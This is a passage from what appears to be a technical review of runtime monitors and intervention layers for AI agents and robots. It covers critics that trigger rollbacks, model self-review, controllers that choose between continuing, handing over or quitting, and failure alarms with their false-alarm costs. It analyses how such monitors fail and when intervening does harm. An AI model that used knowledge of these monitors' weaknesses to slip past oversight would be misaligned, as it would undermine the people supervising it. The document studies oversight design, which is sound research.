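Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. That may be too strong, because they report 54.7% in their main results for what appears to be the same setting. By that figure, the critic's timing recovered nearly 6 of the 8 points lost. Either way, the critic was somewhat informative, but acting on its output still left the agent worse off.

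Changing the threshold did not raise Qwen's success rate to the baseline. The researchers tried six values between 0.4 and 0.9, and the success rates were 51%, 43%, 51%, 54%, 52% and 48%. A stricter threshold should produce fewer interventions and bring results closer to the baseline, so the drop at the strictest settings suggests that chance accounts for much of the variation.

In many disruptions, the agent had the correct answer at once, but the critic interrupted and the agent looked for a different one. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo", when working alone. With the critic, it returned Chinese characters after three interventions instead of the English spelling the question required. In another case, Qwen had correctly identified which *Roseanne* star was in *Scream 2*, but the critic's objection led it to search,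 the critic objected again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

Every disruption the researchers examined was on a task that the agent, working alone, had solved in its first two steps. They recommend banning interventions in those steps and estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points. But early interruptions probably don't explain all the harm. When the researchers allowed rollbacks only after step 5, Qwen still scored 53% on HotPotQA, 4 points below the baseline. On ALFWorld, the same rule lowered its success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%.

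MiniMax's main problem was unanswered questions. On HotPotQA, it left 3.3% of questions unanswered when working alone and 46.1% with interventions, a rise large enough to account for the whole fall in accuracy. The reason MiniMax reacted so much worse than GLM is less clear. The researchers point out that calibration cut GLM's interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task and hardly changed MiniMax's. But when the critic used raw scores, it interrupted both models about equally often, and with rollbacks GLM still matched its baseline on HotPotQA while MiniMax lost 26 points.

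They also report that MiniMax had 7.3 disruptions for every recovery. But in their combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA, MiniMax had 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, and Qwen and GLM had more recoveries than disruptions. Those counts are inconsistent with the losses in the main results, so the success rates are safer evidence.

### Why accurate prediction did not help

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 may still be unable to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. AUROC measures how often the critic correctly ranks a successful run against a failed one, and on a benchmark with many tasks, the two runs nearly always come from different tasks. The critic can therefore score well by recognising which tasks are hard.

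Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A score that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate, using no information about the attempt itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Across larger collections of repeated runs, a score based only on difficulty reached 0.945 overall, while monitors that read the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 or more.

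The critic's 0.94 also pools different tasks, so much of it may reflect differences in task difficulty. That would help explain the low recovery rates. An agent that fails because a task is too hard for it will probably fail again after a rollback, whereas one that made an unlucky choice may well succeed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found that failure predictors for coding agents mostly learned which tasks were hard and which models were weak. Their gain from reading the run itself was statistically equivalent to zero. Yet in a set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between runs of the same model on the same task. A retry could therefore have fixed many failures, but the predictors could not identify which ones.

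The interventions were also crude. A message that something may be wrong gives an agent little information, and more specific advice can work better. *RIPPLE* (2026) inserted different critiques at the same point in a coding agent's run. Compared with no critique, one that named the problem and a way forward raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, while a generic one of the same length raised it by 2.2. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specific feedback led to less than a third as many wrongful blocks as generic feedback.

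However, the quality of the advice depends on which model writes it. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the stock warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and MiniMax's fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

A layer can also be trained to predict the effect of intervening instead of the risk of failure. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, deliberately made an ALFWorld agent's information outdated or incomplete. They trained a selector to decide when to give the agent a fresh look at its surroundings, using pairs of runs from the same saved state, one with the fresh look and one without (branching, which the next section covers). On new tasks the selector raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, or nine more successes in 300 runs, and it never intervened when the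 agent's information was correct. The gain is small, and the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot before anyone switches a critic on. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without it, estimates *p*, *r* and *d*, and deploys the critic only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. Their own pilot used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, below the failure rate, and the formula predicts a gain:

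0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

The pilot's predicted gain of 4.5 points and its observed gain of 4.7 are calculated from the same counts, so their close match doesn't confirm the formula. The published rates fit 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each) in which the agent succeeded 16 times without the critic. The critic would have disrupted 9 of those successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures, for a net gain of 7 successes, or 4.7 points. The difference between 4.5 and 4.7 is due to rounding.

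The full run of 202 tasks was a real test of the pilot's prediction. The agent's baseline success rate was 5.8% instead of 10.7%, so there were fewer successes to disrupt, and the pilot's recovery and disruption rates imply a gain of about 8 points. Rollback gained 2.1 points with raw scores and 1.1 with calibrated ones. (The paper also gives 4.7 points for the full run, but its success rates of 5.8% and 7.9% do not support that figure.) The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size about fourfold or more.

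The disruption rate is imprecise because it rests on about 16 runs. Nine disruptions out of 16 are compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 77%, and the real uncertainty is wider because some of those runs repeat the same task. The sign of the pilot's result was also in doubt, since a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time if recoveries and disruptions were equally likely. This weakness is inherent in the rule, which favours critics for agents that nearly always fail, because those agents provide the fewest successes from which to estimate disruption. The later section on test design covers how many tasks a test needs.

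The pilot has also predicted later results on only one benchmark. For HotPotQA and GAIA, the researchers calculated recovery and disruption rates from the same runs whose losses those rates were meant to explain. They call applying a pilot's estimates from one kind of task to another "untested and likely unreliable".

Small pilots can still be useful when the differences that matter are large. A fall like MiniMax's, from 64% to 38%, would mean about 32 successes against 19 in a 50-task pilot, which a developer would probably notice. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) used 20 labelled tasks to choose which of two models to run on each benchmark, a choice that needed only overall success rates. This approach did better at lower cost than always using the stronger model.

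### An agent compared with itself

A more basic problem with recovery and disruption rates is that agents' results vary from run to run even when nobody intervenes. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on any task, independently each time. Someone runs it twice on the same tasks and labels the second run "with critic", although there is no critic. Both runs succeed on 36% of tasks and both fail on 16%. Only the first succeeds on 24%, and only the second succeeds on another 24%.

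disruption rate = 24 ÷ 60 = 40%

recovery rate = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

net effect = 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0

The imaginary critic ruins two in five good runs and rescues three in five bad ones. An analyst needs the net effect to judge whether the critic helps, because neither rate is enough on its own.

The threshold is also misleading when applied to other tasks. Here it is 0.40, exactly the agent's failure rate. If the agent moves to harder tasks and fails 80% of the time, the formula predicts a gain of 0.80 × 0.60 − 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points, even though there is no critic. A second run on the harder tasks would show 20% recovery and 80% disruption, which again gives no net effect. The prediction is wrong because the recovery and disruption rates include the agent's own randomness, which changes with the difficulty of the tasks.

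Real agents are less random than this one, but still random enough to matter. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. One agent solved 63.5% of tasks on average. It solved 49.1% in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one, so its result varied between attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. The same agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass through the benchmark to another. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next word did not remove the variation.

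The HotPotQA results allow a rough check on how much of the disruption was of this kind. Keeping the better of two ordinary attempts would have raised Qwen's success rate by 11 points, so on about 11 tasks in 100 the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. By symmetry, the first succeeds and the second fails on about 11 more. A plain rerun would therefore show about 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions. The run with the critic had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so it disrupted no more tasks than a rerun would. Its net loss of 4 tasks comes from having fewer recoveries, and chance could explain that, since a fair coin tossed 18 times splits at least as unevenly as 11 to 7 about half the time. The same doubt applies to accounts of the agent abandoning correct answers after a warning, because it might have missed some of those questions on a second try anyway. None of this affects the MiniMax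 result.

The remedy is to run the agent a second time without the critic and count how many outcomes change. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes an equivalent control for studies that alter a prompt and observe the output. It compares the effect of the alteration with the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In one medical dataset, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after that comparison.

### Models that review their own answers

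The critic can also be the same model that did the work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Accuracy fell for every model on both main benchmarks, although many researchers at the time believed that language models could improve their answers this way. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

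Earlier studies had found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Revision could therefore never replace a right answer with a wrong one, which amounts to setting the disruption rate to zero. Some other gains disappeared when the methods were compared at the same number of responses. Debate among several copies of a model reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

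Review hurts most where a model is already good, because there are more right answers to disrupt and fewer wrong ones to correct. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%.

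Some apparent self-correction has nothing to do with reasoning. A second attempt may score higher only because the grading program can find the answer in the text. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from changes in the answer itself, and found that readability mattered more where unreadable answers were common. In five tests of two much larger models, review raised measured accuracy by up to 27.5 points without any net improvement in the answers that were readable both times. Unreadable answers can also make an intervention look harmful. In one of the HotPotQA runs counted as disruptions, Qwen reasoned correctly but returned a line of code instead of "yes".

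Results for the newest models are mixed. In *SciΠvot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models pairs of research plans, one written by an AI agent and one corrected by a senior scientist, and asked which to pursue. A first review changed 422 wrong choices to right ones and 302 right choices to wrong ones, raising average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. But when there are only two options and accuracy starts below 50%, switching answers at random also raises accuracy. The models reversed about 31% of their right choices and 28% of their wrong ones, so the review did slightly worse than random switching would have. A second review corrected 264 wrong choices but made 305 right ones wrong.

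Review worked much better in *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen recent models chose a design for a computer system using a simulator with a flaw that sometimes changed the best choice. Across all the models, review corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors, and twelve of the thirteen became more accurate. GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 of its 21 errors and changed 1 of its 153 right answers to a wrong one. It had been wrong only 12% of the time before review, so review can help even an agent that usually succeeds, provided the agent rarely abandons a right answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, made 17 corrections and 15 new errors.

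These reviews came after the model had given an answer, so they don't show how current agents would handle a false alarm in the middle of a job. The source of the gains is also unclear, because Hwang and colleagues did not compare review with an independent second attempt. The review prompt pointed the models to the simulator and let them open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 31 corrections and 10 new errors, had read the flawed code in 4% of its first attempts and in 80% of cases by the end of the review.

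## Handing over, continuing or quitting from the same point in a run

A failure score estimates how likely an agent is to fail, but not whether intervening would help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much a safety layer loses by relying on such a score. They paused small agents partway through ALFWorld's household tasks and tried each action from the same point: letting the agent continue, handing the task to a stronger helper, and quitting.

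### Equal risk, different best actions

Suppose three runs each have an 82% chance of failing if the agent continues. They differ in how likely the helper is to succeed if it takes over. In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, quitting scores 0 and a handover costs 0.05. (They also charge 0.01 per step, which this made-up example leaves out.)

| Helper's chance of success | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Intervention value of handing over | Best action |
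|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.64 | +0.75 | 0 | +1.39 | Hand over |
| 40% | −0.64 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.39 | Quit |
| 18% | −0.64 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.05 | Quit |

The intervention value, which Lin and colleagues call the intervention advantage, is the expected outcome if the layer acts minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. When acting and continuing are the only options, its sign shows which is better. With a third option, the sign may not be enough to identify the best choice. In the middle row, handing over is better than continuing, but quitting is better than both. A rule that uses only the 82% has to treat all three runs the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

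The layer can decide from failure risk alone when the only alternative to continuing has a fixed value. If it can only let the agent continue or quit, continuing is worth 1 − 2*p* at failure risk *p* and quitting is worth 0, so the agent should quit when *p* exceeds 50%. Lin and colleagues trace this reasoning to Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when a classifier should decline to answer. A handover has no fixed value, because the helper's chances of success depend on the state of the run. In research on "learning to defer", a system therefore refers a case only if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking.

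Some recent systems still decide when to hand over based on risk alone. *LEASH* (2026) moves computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one. It acknowledges that its score estimates the weaker agent's risk of failure, not the benefit of switching, and that the score may be a poor guide when both agents struggle with the same task.

### Branching

Branching supplies the outcomes that an ordinary log leaves out:

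1. Run the agent on a task without intervening, and record every step.
2. Choose a decision point in the recording.
3. Restart the task and replay the recorded actions up to that point. Discard the replay if it differs from the recording at any step.
4. Run each available action from there to the end of the task. Quitting ends the run at once.
5. Compare the scores.

The researchers used these scores to train controllers that choose one of the three actions based only on what has happened in the run so far, without trying the others. The main test used only tasks that had not appeared in training.

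Zhang and colleagues ran each branch only once. To see how much the agents' randomness mattered, they ran both continuation and handover five times from a sample of 72 decision points. The best action changed at 3 of them, and at 6 of 72 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Chance therefore had little influence on their main results.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a stricter control to test AI supervisors. The researchers restore a run, replace one of the agent's actions with the supervisor's choice, and let the agent finish the run five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from the supervisor's. A supervisor therefore gets no credit for fixing failures that a restart alone would have fixed. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at repairing failed runs when given the whole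 record afterwards, but it was the weakest of five at supervising runs as they happened, before it was clear which would fail.

### What a replay check can miss

If two branches start from different states, an evaluator may mistake the effect of that difference for an effect of the intervention. Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. Only 42 replays matched the recording in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

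Many of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 runs, the first difference was in the text of a login token, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the same database changes and test results. The checks can also miss a difference that matters. Two replays of one run passed every check but had different login tokens. When the researchers ran the same follow-up program from both, it changed a playlist in one, but the app rejected its login in the other.

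Restoring a saved state instead of replaying the actions has a similar weakness. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this in an environment where tools failed at random 5% of the time. In 17 of 24 cases, five restorations of the same state disagreed even though the restored states looked identical, because the saved state left out the position in the stream of random numbers. Saving that position as well made the replays exact.

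Outside a simulator, some actions can't be replayed. If an agent has emailed a customer, a new branch can omit the email from its record, but the customer still has it. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) makes this point about external effects in general.

### Regret, and a change of training label

Zhang and colleagues scored each controller by its regret, averaged over all decision points:

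regret = score of the best available action − score of the chosen action

If a handover would have scored 0.85 and the controller quit, its regret at that point is 0.85. The best action is chosen in hindsight and may have scored highest partly by luck, so average regret is somewhat too high. Comparisons between controllers on the same branches don't have this problem.

The main test used two agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 568 decision points. The helper was ALFWorld's built-in expert planner, which the researchers call an oracle. A typical failure-triggered layer, which continues at low risk and hands over or quits at higher risk, had a regret of 0.506, compared with 0.110 for a controller trained on the branch outcomes.

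Those two systems differed in several ways, so the researchers also compared versions that differed only in what the model learned to predict. All versions used the same 26 features of the run, the same type of prediction model and, except in the last row of the table, the same rule for turning a prediction into an action. The last row uses a different rule because it combines two predictions. The right-hand column comes from a second set of runs, with decision points spread over the whole task.

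| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The score if the agent continues | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the helper succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The intervention value | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The score if the helper takes over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

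Switching the label from the agent's failure to the helper's score cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Part of the original regret probably came from poorly chosen thresholds, since the researchers set them using as few as 4 decision points per run. But even when they chose the failure score's thresholds using the test answers, which no deployed system could do, regret fell only to 0.275.

The helper's score worked better than the intervention value because it also indicated when to quit. When the expert could not rescue a run, the agent usually couldn't either. Relying on the helper's score alone failed when the researchers stopped the expert after two steps. Regret was then 0.316 with the helper's score, 0.232 with the failure label, and 0.106 with predictions of both the helper's score and the agent's. A layer that can quit therefore needs to estimate the results of both continuing and handing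 over.

On the second set of runs, handing over at every decision point had a regret of 0.263, slightly better than the failure-triggered layer's 0.286. With a helper this strong, using the failure score to decide when to ask for help was no better than always asking.

The selector that Xiao and colleagues trained to predict the effect of a fresh look offers weaker support. Its interventions led to 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions, while a detector of faulty information that intervened about as often led to 6 recoveries and no disruptions. The selector's net gain was therefore only three successes larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

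### Why recalibration doesn't help

Developers often recalibrate a score by adjusting its values to be closer to observed failure rates while preserving their order. If *T* is the recalibration curve, *g* the score and *t* a threshold, then *T*(*g*) > *T*(*t*) exactly when *g* > *t*. Any threshold on the new score therefore selects the same cases as some threshold on the old one, and runs with equal scores before recalibration still have equal scores after it.

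Such ties and near-ties were common where they mattered most, among decision points with a failure score above 0.7. Handing over was the best action at 46% of these points, and quitting was best at 48%. The two kinds of points were mixed together all along the scale, so no score threshold can separate them.

Recalibrating the agent's own stated confidence with Platt scaling, a standard method, cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318. Isotonic regression, which merges some neighbouring scores into one value, raised the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462.

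Recalibration can still help an operator who has fixed a threshold in advance, such as intervening whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. It brings the predicted risk closer to the observed frequency, but it can't add information about the helper.

### A live test on 300 new tasks

The last experiment replaced the oracle with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and let the controllers make decisions after each of the agent's steps. The researchers also ran the agents without intervention as a baseline. A success scores 1 point, and the last column of the table, calculated here from the published rates, shows how many points a failure must lose before quitting every task after one step scores higher.

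| Policy | Success | Failure | Tasks handed over | Average score | Quitting is better if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 | 0.07 |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 60.0% | 100% | −0.391 | 0.36 |
| Failure-triggered layer | 37.3% | 36.0% | 48.0% | −0.146 | 0.62 |
| Controller trained on branches | 45.0% | 26.7% | 35.0% | +0.020 | 1.11 |
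| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.010 | – |

Unlike the critics in the previous section, the failure-triggered layer was much better than no layer, raising success by 13 points and more than halving failures. The controller trained on branches did better still, with fewer handovers, and its average score was higher in all six groups of 50 tasks.

Yet at the researchers' chosen penalty of 1 point per failure, the failure-triggered layer scored worse than giving up on every task. The better controller beat giving up by only 0.03, and Zhang and colleagues give no interval for that difference. If a failure carries no penalty beyond the lost success, every policy in the table beats quitting. Whether a policy beats quitting therefore depends on the penalty, although controllers retrained for a different penalty would also behave differently.

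The test doesn't show whether the better controller gained by choosing better moments to hand over or by giving up on the right tasks. The researchers suggest comparing controllers with the same handover budget.

### Weak helpers and other agents

Training on branch outcomes helped less on other benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, it lowered regret from 0.245 to 0.169. The gains were smaller still on two reasoning benchmarks, where the "helper" was the same model checking its own answer. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotPotQA, though the HotPotQA difference could be chance.

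To see whether weak checking was to blame, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if every check gave the right answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA. With perfect checks, the failure risk *p* is again enough to decide whether to check. On these benchmarks a wrong answer deducts 0.5 points and a check deducts 0.1, so checking always scores 0.9 and continuing scores 1 − 1.5*p* on average. Checking is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 1/15, or about 7%.

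In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested different responses to the same alarms, using a larger agent (Qwen3.6-27B) on real software problems. The agent solved 66.6% of the problems without intervention, 66.8% when an alarm made it restart from scratch, and 71.8% when it restarted with the option to reuse the interrupted run's code edits. The published rates imply about 4.6 recoveries and 4.4 disruptions per 100 runs for the plain restart, and 6.6 recoveries and 1.4 disruptions when the agent could reuse its edits. Restarting with that option used 44% more computing than a single run. The alarms came from a monitor trained to predict failure, so such a monitor can be useful if false alarms do little damage. A separate system that sent the agent written feedback lowered its success rate to 63.4%.

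Branching also takes computing time. Running both continuation and handover took about twice as long as running continuation alone. In a separate test, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the predictions were least certain, kept 92% of the gain. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) avoids branching. It runs a small and a large model once each on every training task, and where only the large model succeeds, a third model marks when a handover would have been useful. On ALFWorld, a 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 12.7% of tasks alone and 45.5% with the switching rule. The 27-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50.7% alone, at about 40% higher cost. But the labels depend on the third model's judgement of when a rescue was still possible, which branching would have tested directly.

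The strongest results all come from ALFWorld, with agents of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The label comparison also used an expert built into the simulator. Nobody has repeated that comparison with a realistic helper, and Zhang and colleagues list this as the next experiment. More capable agents may need rescuing in fewer runs, and the share of high-risk runs in which handing over is the best action could be quite different from 46%.

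## Failure alarms on robots and the price of false alarms

When a robot arm stops partway through a task, someone usually has to put the objects back before it can try again. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) counted that work when it compared failure alarms with never intervening. On its two main sets of tasks, it found no evidence that any of the alarms reduced the total work needed to complete a task, although most of the alarms scored well at detecting failures.

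### The robots, the alarms and the responses

Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the simulated arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers ran them on 481 variants of ten basic tasks. The variants came from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which made a standard benchmark harder by changing the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position and other conditions. OpenVLA-OFT failed on 66 variants and π0.5 on 55. In every failure, the arm ran out of time at step 220.

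The researchers tested four kinds of alarm:

- Steps since progress measures how long ago the gripper last moved more than a centimetre.
- Action jerk measures how abruptly the commands to the arm change.
- Sampling disagreement, used only with π0.5, asks the model for eight possible actions and measures how much they differ.
- The last kind, used only with OpenVLA-OFT, copies *SAFE* (2025), in which a small network learns from successful and failed runs to read signs of failure in the model's internal features.

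After an alarm, the system could let the arm continue, run a scripted recovery, or stop and reset. In the recovery, the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it is holding, and backs away, and control returns to the model after 20 or 30 steps. The researchers tested continuing and recovery by branching from saved states 128,340 times in total, and they calculated the loss from resetting.

### The recoverability horizon

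An alarm can help save the current attempt only if some response still works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define the recoverability horizon as the latest saved state from which at least one available response has an estimated 50% or higher chance of finishing the task in the time left. They ran each response 4 to 16 times from each state and deliberately kept their estimates of its chance of success low, so two successes in four tries did not meet the threshold. If no state in a run meets it, the run has no horizon.

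The table shows how many failed runs had a horizon. For the last two rows, the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding random errors to its movements on the original tasks.

| Condition | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, harder variants | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, harder variants | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, smaller errors | 51 | 50 | 43 |
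| OpenVLA-OFT, larger errors | 87 | 51 | 41 |

When either response was allowed, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row were recoverable. The median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for recovery. With π0.5, recovery instead lowered the median from step 90 to step 70.

A failed run that is recoverable by continuing probably failed through bad luck, since the same model often succeeds from the same state. Nearly all the failures in the third row were of this kind, and the script mostly wasted time there. In 52 of the 66 failures in the first row, continuing did not qualify as a recovery from any saved state, so the model needed to do something else. Backing away and trying again was enough in 20 of those 52.

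The horizon is hard to see from outside. For OpenVLA-OFT under continuing, it typically came 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp the object and 34 steps before the arm dropped it. In more than half of the failures where the researchers could compare alarm times with the horizon for continuing, every alarm came after it. But alarms at random moments also came too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so a late alarm is weak evidence of a bad detector.

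### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping can be worthwhile even after the horizon, because it ends a doomed attempt sooner. To weigh that benefit against the harm of false alarms, the researchers measured both in resets. They assumed that a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset, and that the robot keeps making new attempts until one succeeds. If nobody intervenes, a failing run continues to step 220, and the reset happens then.

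A correct alarm therefore saves only the steps between the alarm and the time limit. A false alarm costs an unnecessary reset and a new attempt, minus the steps that were left in the interrupted run. The two balance when the share of successful runs with a false alarm is:

*f\** = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*d* × *c* × (*T*f − *t*d)] ÷ [1 + *c* × (*t*fa − *T*s) + *C*]

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on the harder variants, with the steps-since-progress alarm.

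| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| *d* | Share of failures that trigger the alarm | 0.879 |
| *c* | Cost of one step, in resets (0.1 ÷ 97) | 0.00103 |
| *T*f | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| *t*d | Average time of a correct alarm | step 133.0 |
| *t*fa | Average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| *T*s | Length that falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.0 steps |
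| *C* | Cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes | 0.2972 resets |

Each correct alarm saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm costs 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets, as much as 14 correct alarms save. There are also 6.3 successful runs for every failure. The formula gives:

*f\** = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 ÷ 1.241 = 0.0101, or 1.01%

The researchers set the alarm's threshold to produce false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the alarm would stop about 121 failures, saving 11 resets. It would also stop 63 runs that were going to succeed, losing 78 resets. Over about 800 completed tasks, the net loss of 67 resets adds 0.0835 resets per task (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139), a 28% increase. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

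Even an ideal detector, which flags every failure at the first step (*d* = 1, *t*d = 0), must keep its false-alarm rate below a ceiling of 2.78–3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02–2.39% for π0.5 to do better than never intervening. (The paper's abstract combines these ranges as 2.0–3.3%, while its introduction gives only the one for OpenVLA-OFT.) The ceiling is lowest when false alarms come just before a run would have finished, since stopping then saves no time. A real detector below the ceiling can still do harm. Sampling disagreement had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% on π0.5, but was still estimated to be worse than never intervening, by the equivalent of 0.0235 resets per task.

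In the model, the attempt after a false alarm is a random draw from all the tasks, but a robot that was succeeding would probably succeed again on the same task. A false alarm would then add about 1.05 resets instead of 1.24, which is too small a change to make this alarm worth using.

### Good detection scores and no savings

Someone choosing an alarm by the usual measures would have expected better results. The researchers evaluated 15 combinations of alarm and test condition on five such measures. Three were AUROC over the whole run, over an early part of it, and before step 100. The fourth was a score that *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduced to combine precision, recall and speed of detection. The fifth was the share of alarms that came by the horizon. An alarm passed if it beat a reference value by more than chance would explain.

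| Test | Passes |
|---|---|
| Five detection and timing measures | 61 of 75 |
| Cheaper than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |
| Cheaper than never intervening | 0 of 15 |

These counts overstate the evidence, because the measures are related and the conditions share the same ten basic tasks. The last row also doesn't prove that all 15 combinations did harm, since some of their intervals include zero. In all four conditions, an artificial alarm with advance information about which runs would fail did better than never intervening, so it was possible to pass the test.

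The copies of *SAFE* passed all 30 of their detection and timing tests but failed every cost comparison because of their alarm threshold. *SAFE*'s method limits false alarms to a chosen rate only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set it for a 5% false-alarm rate on some tasks and tested it on others, where one version's rate averaged 26.5%. That version added about half a reset to the cost of each completed task.

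The AUROC figures were also inflated. Because every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Restricting the comparison to an early part of each run lowered the AUROC for steps since progress from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run still going at step 168 did worse than never intervening by only 0.0038 resets per task, a difference that could be due to chance.

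The comparison with random alarms was too easy to pass. The researchers reversed the steps-since-progress score so that the alarm fired when the arm was moving well. This reversed alarm failed every detection and timing test but beat random alarms in all four conditions.

They also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new runs, so minimising cost had effectively turned the alarm off.

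### More failures, cheaper resets and gentler responses

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues write that their finding is "not a universal no-intervention result". On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which failed more often, their copy of *SAFE* did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. None of these gains counts as a pass in the table above, probably because the test used there accounted for similarities between variants of the same task.

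If the other inputs in the worked example stay the same and the failure rate rises from 14% to 34%, the break-even rate rises from 1.0% to 2.4%. At a failure rate of 50% it is 3.5%, but it can't rise much above 6% because each new attempt is also more likely to fail, which makes restarting less worthwhile. With this reset penalty, no failure rate would justify false alarms on 7.25% of successful runs. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a robot model that succeeds on 98.2% of the original benchmark's tasks. At that 1.8% failure rate, even the ideal detector would break even with false alarms on only about 0.4% of successful runs.

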